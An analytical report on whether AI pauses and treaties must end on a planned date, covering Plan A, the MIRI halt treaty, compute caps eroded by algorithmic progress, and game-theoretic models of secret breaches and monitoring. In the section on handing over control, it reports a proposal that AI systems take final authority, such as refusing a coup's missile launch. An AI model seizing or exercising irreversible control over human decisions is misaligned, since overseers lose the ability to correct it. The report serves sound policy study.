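# The decay of AI pauses and treaties as an argument against indefinite delay

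## The argument and the agreements it is about

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies have made it their stated goal, and many of the researchers who fear the result want governments to delay it. They disagree about how the delay should end. Some want states to stop the work until the dangers are gone, even if that takes decades, and a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty for this purpose. Others argue that no agreement to hold back a technology will last forever, so the parties should plan from the start to end the delay on a date they choose, and use the time they have until then.

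*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in July 2026 under the name Plan A, makes a very detailed version of that case. Its six authors, who include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a reader's summary that quotes it, *AI 2040* argues against stopping completely because treaties cannot last forever, and gives the example of the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals and fell apart after thirty years. If Plan A's deal also fell apart, the race to superintelligence would resume, and *AI 2040* argues that it would be better for this to happen soon and in good conditions than later and in chaos.

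In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, lists four risks of going too slowly. The first is that the deal collapses. Alongside START, he cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years. The second is secret defection, where defection means breaking an agreement, openly or covertly, while others keep it. A state that had hidden a small share of its chips might need somewhat more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. The third is that chips and algorithms keep improving until a dangerous system needs only modest hardware. The fourth, which the scenario's main text leaves out, is that while the world waits, it remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that good AI might have prevented. This risk would count against delay even if treaties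 never collapsed, so it is a separate argument.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not set the argument out in steps. In steps it would run:

1. Every agreement to hold back AI has some chance of collapsing in each year that it lasts.
2. A forced ending is worse than a planned one.
3. The safety that each further year of delay buys eventually shrinks.
4. So there is a date after which waiting costs more than it gains.

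### What would support each premise

Premise 1 is about the hazard rate, which here means the chance per unit of time that an agreement collapses, given that it has held so far. Even a small hazard makes collapse likely over time if it stays constant. At 5% a year, an agreement has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and about a 21% chance of lasting thirty. But premise 1 can be true even if the hazard falls. If it began at 10% and halved every year, the agreement would have a better than 80% chance of never collapsing. The slogan that treaties cannot last for ever is therefore stronger than premise 1. It is also stronger than the argument needs, since the argument depends only on the hazard staying high enough, over the years under discussion, to matter when choosing the length of a delay.

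The relevant evidence is how long comparable past agreements lasted, and whether old ones broke more or less often than young ones. START is one case, though it fits the argument slightly awkwardly. The first START treaty was signed in 1991, according to Northeastern University, and entered into force in 1994, according to Just Security. *From Treaty to Uncertainty* (Ibrahim, 2026) dates its successor, New START, from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026. "Thirty years" is therefore about right for the series, counting from 1994, but New START alone lasted fifteen. Russia suspended it in 2023, but it ended because its term expired. That expiry was foreseeable for years, whereas the argument warns of sudden breakdown. A treaty's legal status also doesn't settle whether the parties hold back. Just Security notes that SALT II never entered into force, yet both sides largely observed its limits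 until 1986.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is an obvious case against the argument. It has been in force since 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. It has survived failures, including North Korea's departure.

Premise 2 compares two endings that no one has observed, because there has never been a treaty on superintelligence. The evidence has to come from models of how fast a race would resume and from reasoning about what each side would have when it did. Much depends on compute, the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that the world's compute would keep growing during a deal, so if the deal broke, the racers might have ten or even a hundred times as much as they would have had without the delay. Since progress depends heavily on compute, the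 second race would go faster than the first.

That depends on what the parties build in the meantime, though, and they could build something else. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter proposes that the deal include destroying a large part of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that those factories depend on. The commenter guesses that even an all-out race would then need ten to twenty years to get back to where it was, and the parties could use those years to revive the deal. Someone replies that this may be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a much bigger advantage in a world with little compute than in a world with a lot.

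Plan A has its own device for softening a collapse, which is to have the data centres built under the deal destroyed if the deal ends. I̶t̶

 also takes some force out of premise 2. If the destruction worked perfectly, a collapse in 2036 would return everyone to roughly the race they had left, which is bad but no worse for the wait. The better Plan A's safeguard works, the weaker its authors' reason for hurrying.

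Premise 3 is the hardest to test because it rests on expert judgement about alignment, the unsolved research problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Kokotajlo thinks that a few months will not be enough to solve it and that a year probably will not be either. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. If they had the help of a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed, he finds it plausible that the work would take a few years. On this view, the premise's "eventually" covers a period in which the returns to waiting are small at first, become very large once the AI researchers arrive, and decline when they have finished.

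Some people expect the returns from a halt to pick up again much later. A commenter in the same discussion holds that the world should use the extra decades to raise human intelligence, by genetic or other means. One of the scenario's authors answers that raising the whole population's intelligence by the amount the commenter has in mind would take at least forty years, even if everything went extremely quickly. If it did take forty, the fiftieth year of a halt might be worth more than the fifteenth, and ending the halt at the first sign of shrinking returns would have been too early.

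Premise 4 is an inference from the other three, so no observation bears on it directly. Whether the inference holds depends on how fast the hazard and the yearly gain fall relative to each other. The premise also does not specify when the date comes. Alexander wants a plan for finishing within "a decade or two", and judges that his other considerations also point to decades rather than centuries. Many who favour a long halt could accept decades. One participant in the discussion of the scenario argues for a variant that restricts the supply of compute, and expects it to provide fifteen to thirty years in many cases. The practical disagreement is therefore often between ten years and thirty, which the observation that nothing lasts for ever cannot settle.

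### Pledges, moratoria and treaties

START and the Iran deal are agreements between states, but people apply the same reasoning to much weaker commitments, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of commitment.

A company pledge is a promise that one developer makes about its own conduct. The company can rewrite it, and its competitors take on no obligation in return. In an agreement among companies, each holds back because the others do. This removes some of the competitive pressure, but outsiders are free to carry on and nobody has a state's powers to enforce the agreement. A national moratorium is law, so a government can inspect and punish within its borders, though a later government can repeal it. A treaty extends the obligation across borders, but each state must satisfy itself that the others comply, and can usually find a way out if it wants one.

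These commitments also differ in how they can fail without anyone breaking them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, estimates that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American–Chinese agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. These are rough figures for reaching today's frontier, and superintelligence may be a good deal further off. Still, they suggest that an American moratorium could stop serving its purpose within a year even if every American company obeyed it. A hazard rate estimated from broken treaties would not include such failures.

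In this report, a pause is a temporary stop to advancing the most capable AI, whether by one company, several companies or states. Plan A contains a pause of this kind. A halt, such as the MIRI treaty, is a stop that states enforce with no fixed end date.

### Plan A and the MIRI treaty

Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* (2026) that Plan A is meant to give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. An American president faces the choice in 2028 or 2029, and the United States and China make a deal in 2029. New training stops for a while as the two governments work out where the chips are and how to check on each other. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems under a ceiling that both countries raise together, until the systems reach the level of top human experts around 2035. The parties then pause development for about five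 years while they put enormous numbers of these systems to work on alignment, inside data centres built to contain them. Development resumes in 2040. This is slow only compared with the alternative. Rodriguez and Cox describe an economy that roughly doubles every year and a United States in which 8% of people still have jobs by 2036–37. Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

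The MIRI draft has the narrower purpose of preventing superintelligence until people can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and restricts research that would make the cap useless. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades" and tie its end to conditions instead of a fixed year. Those conditions may include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They accept that a pause of about five years might cut the risk substantially, but they worry that it might not be enough and that nobody can tell in advance. Leaders can end a long halt early if alignment turns out to be easy, but if they planned for five years and needed twenty,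 they would have to negotiate the rest under pressure.

The MIRI team does not dispute premise 1. They write that the agreement should last as long as necessary, but that this "may not be practical". Countries outside it might keep developing AI, and members might run secret projects. Leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that a hidden project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. But the team rejects the step from this premise to a planned date, because they have much less confidence that the work will be done by then.

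Kokotajlo and his co-authors leave the question open. Their scenario includes a full shutdown, Plan S, as an alternative to Plan A. They say the choice should depend on how stable the deal is and on whether moving to more capable AI early in the deal helps with safety or adds to the danger. In the discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project concedes that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

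### Restarting development and handing over control

Under Plan A, developers resume building more capable systems in 2040, and a handoff takes place the same year. A handoff means giving AI systems control over decisions that people could not later take back. The argument from decaying agreements applies differently to these two events.

The passage about START concerns the first, and says that a race will resume some day and that a planned resumption is better. Alexander uses the same worry to argue for the second. He sees broken deals, secret defection and nuclear war as cases of humans doing bad things, and thinks that once people are very certain they have fully aligned AI, they should give it the final say over the systems that make such things possible. In his example, elected and unelected leaders would still make day-to-day policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and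 would refuse if someone tried to launch them during a coup.

In his account, the handoff comes before superintelligence. The systems that take control are the expert-level ones of the 2030s, and he thinks trusting a superintelligence would require a stricter standard of proof. He says the scenario starts the final burst of development soon after the handoff just to keep the story moving. If the AIs in charge wanted until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should let them take that time, because by then the risks of going slowly would be mostly gone.

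If the problem is that the world's safety depends on an agreement that may break, a handoff addresses it, since a handoff is meant to stop human governments from breaking anything important. A restart leaves the problem in place, because two states that raise the ceiling together still depend on each other to respect it, now with more dangerous systems available. But governments can stop a restart that goes badly, at least for a time, while a handoff is by definition something they cannot undo. Someone might therefore reasonably accept a date for resuming development and refuse one for giving up control.

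Setting a date for giving up control also assumes that there will be an AI fit to receive it. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so 2040 is a target that the parties may miss. This report uses "handoff window" to mean the period after alignment is judged good enough and before the agreement can no longer be relied on. The window is shorter if the treaty fails early or alignment research is slow. If the treaty fails before alignment is judged good enough, there is no window, and premises 1 to 3 could all be true without there being any good day to hand over control. Kokotajlo thinks that alignment is probably solvable given enough time and a well-run Plan A, but when asked for his view all things considered, he says that people are not going to solve these problems in time.

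## How better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power

A treaty on AI can fail even if every party obeys it, both because outsiders can catch up and because algorithms improve. The MIRI draft relies on a compute cap, a legal limit on the number of operations that developers may use to train a model. Limiting operations is sensible because the chips that perform them are expensive, specialised and fairly easy to track. But researchers keep finding methods that reach a given capability with fewer operations, a trend known as algorithmic progress. A fixed cap that puts dangerous systems out of reach this year may therefore allow them some years later.

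Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is slightly below what DeepSeek used for V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025, and the team chose it partly as a "buffer against algorithmic progress". If the compute needed for any given capability falls to a third every year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve after one year what would have taken 3 × 10^24 at the start, and after five years what would have taken about 240 × 10^24. The lower limit would weaken at the same rate. After 4.2 years, a run of just under 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report, would match the capability of the largest run that was legal at the start. That run would take about a week on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft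 leaves unmonitored.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

Let R be the compute that a dangerous system would need with today's methods, C the cap, and g the yearly log rate of algorithmic progress. This rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the needed compute falls each year, so a threefold fall gives a g of ln 3, or about 1.1. After t years a dangerous system needs R × e^(−gt) operations. The cap loses its force when that figure has fallen to C, which takes T years:

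T = ln(R/C) / g

Suppose that a dangerous system would today need 1,000 times the compute the cap allows. The cap would stop blocking that system after about 6.3 years if the needed compute falls 3x a year, 3.9 years at 6x, 2.5 at 16x and 1.7 at 60x. Researchers have published all four rates, but the ratio of 1,000 is invented. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. If no amount of compute would produce them with today's methods, R has no value and the formula does not apply.

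The time depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so an error in the ratio matters less than an error in the rate. Making the cap ten times stricter adds only 2.1 years if progress is 3x a year, and about seven months if it is 60x, but doubling g always halves the time. Negotiators would therefore be misdirecting their effort if they argued at length over where to put the cap but adopted an estimate of the rate of progress with little scrutiny.

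A lawful developer can make progress only through better algorithms, because better chips finish a legal run sooner but don't allow a larger one. An illegal project is limited by the hardware it can gather rather than by the cap, so C becomes its starting compute, and the growth of that compute, again as a log rate, adds to g. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys improves by about 1.3x a year. If an illegal project's compute grew at that pace on a fixed budget, the 6.3 years in the example would become 5.1.

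### Why the estimates run from 3x to 60x

The 3x in the MIRI draft comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho et al., 2024). It covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7x a year, and the interval corresponds to the "roughly 2-6x" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The data concern pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text.

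The estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 6x a year comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, so the paper combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models, in which small and large members share the same training recipe, to measure how much capability rises when only compute increases. It attributes any further improvement among leading models to better methods. The three families give such different results that the plausible range runs from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x.

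MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports algorithmic progress of 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that used the least compute for their level of capability at the time, and it includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. One reader commenting on the forum copy calls the figure an overestimate, because later developers are more likely to have tuned their models to the tests and more of the test questions have leaked into the training data. The reader adds that later models tend to reason at length before answering, so part of their advantage may come from compute spent on running them. The author accepts the first two points as limitations but asks why reasoning should not count as progress when the transformer, the design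 behind today's language models, did.

These studies differ in period, method and what they measure. MIRI's figure describes catch-up progress, or how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Frontier progress, which is what better methods add to the largest new training runs, seems to be slower. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, their estimate rose from 6x to 9x. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most advances at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, while shared improvements in algorithms contributed a factor of 7.5. It finds that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier.

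For a halt that begins before anyone has built a dangerous system, I would be wrong to use the catch-up rate without a discount,

 because nobody can catch up with a system that does not exist. Followers today also benefit from methods that leaders publish, and some train their models on the outputs of larger ones. (Ho and colleagues leave such models out of their estimate for this reason.) Under Plan A the case is different. Monitored projects keep moving the frontier until the mid-2030s, so everyone outside them has something to catch up with, and the faster rates become more relevant.

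Other figures in this debate measure slightly different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.22x a year, but this is how fast better algorithms reduce the price of *running* openly available models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. A cap on training does not limit that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by a factor of nearly ten, and that most of the progress may come from better training data. If so, a government that watched only for new algorithms would miss much of what was weakening its cap.

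### Whether progress slows when compute stops growing

All these rates come from years when compute was growing fast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year. Researchers therefore had more and more chips to test ideas on. Under a halt, the number of chips they had would stop growing, and algorithmic progress might slow too, which would make the cap last longer than the example suggests.

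The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, gives an estimate of how much a freeze on compute growth would slow AI development. With Kokotajlo's settings, an automated coder (an AI that can do the programming work of an AI company) arrives in 2030, and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. When one of the model's developers froze the growth of compute for both training and experiments at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrived in 2039, twelve years after the freeze instead of three. The remaining step to superintelligence grew to well over five years. The delay depends heavily on the date of the freeze. When the developer moved the freeze to the start of 2029, the automated coder arrived in March 2031, after about 2.2 years instead of 1.2. A later freeze causes less delay because developers keep the chips they already have, and they would have many more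 by 2029.

At a quarter of the 3x log rate, or about 1.3x a year, the cap in the example would last about 25 years, within the fifteen to thirty years that one participant in the discussion of Plan A expects from restricting the supply of compute. That estimate is probably too long, because the model's fourfold slowdown combines worse conditions for research with training runs that no longer get bigger. The formula already holds the size of training runs fixed, so only the effect on research should change g. In the developer's rough reconstruction, algorithmic progress falls gradually towards 30% of its normal speed and averages about half over the first twelve years. At half the 3x rate, the cap lasts 12.6 years. If the true starting point were 60x, the cap would last only 6.7 years even at a quarter of the rate.

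Researchers can partly test how far past progress depended on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from the finding that algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, these improvements made training less than 10 times more efficient, and adding others from the literature still left the total below 100 times. Much of the missing gain appeared only when they compared designs at different scales. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older design it replaced, the LSTM, to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one.

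Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from the transformer at 352x and the total gain at 3,360x. On a log scale, 88% of that total came from two changes that help more as training runs grow: the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought a gain of only about 20x, or 1.35x a year, which is close to the slow rate at which the cap would last 25 years.

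The MIRI cap, however, is a hundred million times higher than 10^16 FLOP, and well above the budgets of 2023. Developers under it would keep the large gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, and would lose only those that need training runs above the cap. The study also extrapolates far beyond its largest models, which had 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and it leaves out reasoning and other methods that became important after 2023.

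Researchers might also adapt to a limit on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is more compute to use them with, so capabilities eventually stagnate when compute stops growing. But it suggests that the field may have produced algorithms suited to large runs because runs kept getting larger. If compute stayed scarce for many years, researchers would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. An estimate based on the first years of a freeze could therefore overstate how much the freeze slows progress in its fifteenth year.

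In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Half of them would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips, or more total operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

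The half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue that needed little compute might account for only a small part of the gains. Gundlach and colleagues find that a few changes account for most of the improvement and many account for very little. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which presents a review by a team at the University of Chicago, finds that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Barnett's finding still makes it hard to believe that a cap would stop progress altogether, and in the formula even a slow rate eventually uses up the margin. It seems a reasonable guess that a freeze that starts early would slow progress by a factor of two to four, but nobody has observed such a freeze.

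According to MIRI, research in countries outside an agreement could, in the extreme case, cancel the coalition's advantage in compute. But MIRI links progress to compute, so it expects this to take a state with few chips many years.

### Steady progress, sudden jumps and new paradigms

One of the three risks that Scher and colleagues see in continued research is steady improvement at the 3x rate. To keep the same assurance, the authorities would have to cut the size of the smallest clusters they monitor to a third each year. Starting from sixteen H100s, this limit would fall below a single chip in about two and a half years. After that, ordinary consumer computers would gradually become dangerous, and the team doubts that monitoring them would be possible or desirable. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise predicts that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer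 graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Officials could at least see this coming. If the needed compute fell by exactly a factor of three each year, they could test the models that people train legally in the monitored band, measure how much more capable these were than last year's, and estimate how long the cap would remain effective. They would have years to lower the cap or restrict research further.

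A single discovery can use up several years of margin at once. The 2024 estimate of the transformer's gain is 7.2x, or about two years of normal progress. In the formula, a jump by a factor J shortens the remaining time by ln(J)/g, so it removes more years when ordinary progress is slow. A 7.2x jump shortens the cap's life by 1.8 years at the 3x rate and by 7.2 years at a quarter of that rate. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the transformer was worth 352x at 2023 budgets, a discovery of that size would reduce the original 1,000-fold margin to less than threefold. Their study generally helps the case for compute caps, since it suggests that a freeze would slow the average rate of progress. But it also suggests that progress comes in rare, large steps, and the next one could use up most of the margin even if the average rate is slow.

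The jump could also come from getting more out of existing models. By the MIRI team's count, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of their developers had released them for anyone to download, and a treaty cannot recall those copies. The draft therefore limits further training of such models to 10^23 FLOP, but a method that got much more out of a small amount of further training, or out of running a model for longer, would get round the cap on new training runs. Scher and colleagues consider such innovations a major risk to the agreement and its verification.

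Test scores might reveal a jump in AI progress after the fact. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress and found that their method could usually detect it within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. The method also needs a steady supply of new models with published scores. A halt would largely cut off that supply, and a secret project would not publish its scores.

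New paradigms are even harder to plan for. Today's AI depends on deep learning, in which developers train large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Scher and colleagues think other approaches would probably need far less compute, and concede that the agreement would not be robust if one succeeded. The formula doesn't cover this case because R is the compute needed with *today's* methods. If the first success with a new approach needed less compute than the cap, the time left would be zero, and no one could have predicted this from the history of deep learning.

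Two commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A disagree about how likely this is. One thinks that researchers who can communicate freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware. The other doubts that a small laboratory could do it, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That figure is close to the 88% of Gundlach and colleagues, but theirs describes improvements within deep learning up to 2023, so it doesn't show how much compute a different approach would need.

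### When AI does the research

So far g has been a constant, or a constant with occasional jumps. AI systems that do AI research could make it rise. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could carry out the whole process of developing better AI while hardware stayed fixed. Companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. By finding better algorithms, these automated researchers would become more capable or cheaper to run, and would then find further improvements faster.

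Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger. Forethought compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has had to grow, and concludes that the feedback is probably strong enough for progress to accelerate. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI research could lead to far more advanced ones within months, even if the hardware stayed the same. In the example, if g started at the 3x rate and doubled every year, the cap would last about 2.8 years instead of 6.3.

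The evidence that progress depends on compute also counts against this. A million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on the same chips. In the AI Futures Model, additional coding labour alone can raise research effort at most fifteenfold. Forethought accepts that limited experiments and months-long training runs would slow the process, but argues that better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the most valuable ideas show their benefits only in large runs, as the Chicago team's review suggests, a strict cap would seriously hinder automated researchers too.

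Even so, automated research weakens a cap on training in a way that human research does not, because developers can do it with a model they have already trained. Scher and colleagues write that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, an agreement has to control what people run on their chips as well as what they train. That would require more intrusive monitoring, and they are unsure how difficult it would be. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously require such monitoring, but warned that the task would become harder the longer capabilities advanced before an agreement.

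This complicates Plan A, which relies on large numbers of expert-level AI systems to solve alignment during the pause of the late 2030s. Systems that can do alignment research could presumably also do research on algorithms, which the parties would have to prevent while encouraging the alignment work. By then the parties would also have far more chips than developers have today. In the AI Futures Model, a compute freeze loses much of its effect if it starts in 2029 instead of 2027. If a freeze began only once expert-level AI existed, the parties would already have the hardware and AI researchers needed to make the cap obsolete.

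## Secret breaches and the shrinking time to answer them

A cap can become less effective even if everyone obeys it, but governments may also cheat. A government may break an agreement that it would prefer both sides to keep, either because it hopes to win by racing while its rival holds back or because it fears that its rival is already racing in secret. Writers on AI treaties disagree about which motive would be stronger between the United States and China, and the answer affects how much verification an agreement needs.

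### Temptation and fear

Suppose that each of two countries can either hold back or race. Let C be what a country gets if both hold back, R what it gets if both race, T what it gets if it races alone, and S what it gets if it holds back alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > C > R > S. Both countries prefer mutual restraint (C) to a mutual race (R), but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, because T > C and R > S. So both race and get R.

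*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a coefficient for how hostile the two are. A country that slows down to work on safety therefore loses security if its rival does not. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that would hit both countries, and without one the race need not be a dilemma. If the coefficient is below one, two countries that advance together both become more secure by this measure, so they would prefer the race and have no reason to sign a treaty.

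Game theorists call that order, T > R > C > S, Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from a game of this kind, in which each player gets 2 points per round if both race and 1 if both hold back. Restraint becomes attractive because racing builds up a risk of disaster over the game. Two players who always hold back can expect 59 points each, while two who always race can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both do better by holding back once the risk exceeds about 13%.

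If the danger is greater still, a country may not want to race even when its rival holds back. The order of payoffs is then C > T > R > S, known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this order applies to superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as the usual case for racing assumes, then rivals would have a reason to attack the project before it finished, losing control of the result would be disastrous, and the few people who ran the project would gain enormous power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach the same order of payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*.

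In a trust dilemma, a country cheats out of fear. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers both outcomes equally terrible, it builds. Better information about the rival could change that decision, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would not. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees a greater than one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think verification could suffice even if it were far from perfect.

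Which game the two governments are in depends on what they believe. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies how bad they think that catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. If they think it mild and are nearly level, a race is the only stable outcome. If they think it worse, they are in a trust dilemma, and if they think it worse still, each pauses whatever the other does. In some cases, the leader is frightened enough to pause while the laggard races to overtake it. The paper cites surveys and open letters to show that people increasingly see the danger as severe, but these are weak evidence of what a president would do when close to winning. One government with great confidence in its own engineers is enough to turn a trust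 dilemma into something more dangerous, so it seems wise to ask whether an agreement could survive a prisoner's dilemma.

### When one breach can be final

Rivals can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose that they face the same choice every year, and that each holds back until the other cheats and then races for good. A cheater gets T once and R from then on, while a country that complies gets C every year. If δ is the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one, compliance pays when

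δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With T = 3.2, C = 2.5 and R = 1.0, even quite impatient governments would comply, because they need to value next year only 32% as much as this one.

This depends on the injured country still being able to punish a breach by racing, which drops the cheater back to R. If one successful breach gives the cheater a permanent advantage worth T every year, no amount of patience makes compliance the better choice, because T is larger than C in every year to come. Many people expect superintelligence to give such an advantage. But a secret project takes time to win, and until it does, the other side can restart its own work. Deterrence therefore depends on the response window, the time a party has to detect a secret advance and answer it before it becomes decisive.

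Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that a safe pace of development is harder to sustain when rivals are slow to see each other's progress. They model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each can speed up or pause at any moment, and both lose everything in a disaster that becomes more likely as the leading firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, they keep to a safe pace without anyone forcing them, and in between, either outcome can sustain itself. But if new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so a longer delay makes cheating more attractive.

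Their model holds the delay constant. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks what happens to the response window as a pause goes on.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The pause begins when the leader has just built an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

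The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up methods that the leader has already developed. In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81% of the follower's progress. It fades as the gap closes, which leaves the follower to finish the job with its own, much slower research. If that research ran at a constant speed, the follower would need

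ln(1 + u) / k

months to catch a leader that had stopped, where k is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. With research that speeds up over time, as in the full model, the follower needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag.

Under the agreement both countries stop, and the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that their stocks of compute keep doubling every six months, as they build chips and data centres for other purposes. He also assumes diminishing returns, with four times the compute making research only twice as fast. The follower's research capacity therefore doubles every year. If it starts a secret programme one year into the pause, it is as far behind as before but has twice the capacity, and it catches up in 8.61 months. If it starts after two years, it has four times the capacity and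 takes 5.74 months. The catch-up time falls more slowly than capacity rises because diffusion does not depend on the follower's compute.

Inspectors who compared only the two countries' best models would notice no change over those two years. But a rule that worked at the beginning would stop working. If the leader can count on discovering a breach within ten months, it can respond in time to one that begins on the first day, but a breach that begins at the end of the first year would let the follower overtake the leader more than a month before the ten months were up.

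### What it costs to deter a breach

Gan then asks when each country would comply, assuming a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of m findings per month, and that the response window is w months. The chance of uncovering the programme in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the other country restarts and both get R. Otherwise the cheater gets T. Cheating does not pay if

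e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)].

The term ξ measures how tempting a breach is compared with cooperation. If the window for answering a breach halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring to resist the same temptation.

They also have to be willing to pay for it. Each unit of monitoring costs a country η, and without an agreement the country would get R. It will therefore join only if C − ηm is at least R, or

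m ≤ (C − R) / η.

A level of monitoring can satisfy both conditions only if the window is at least ξη/(C − R) months long. Gan calls this minimum length the critical window.

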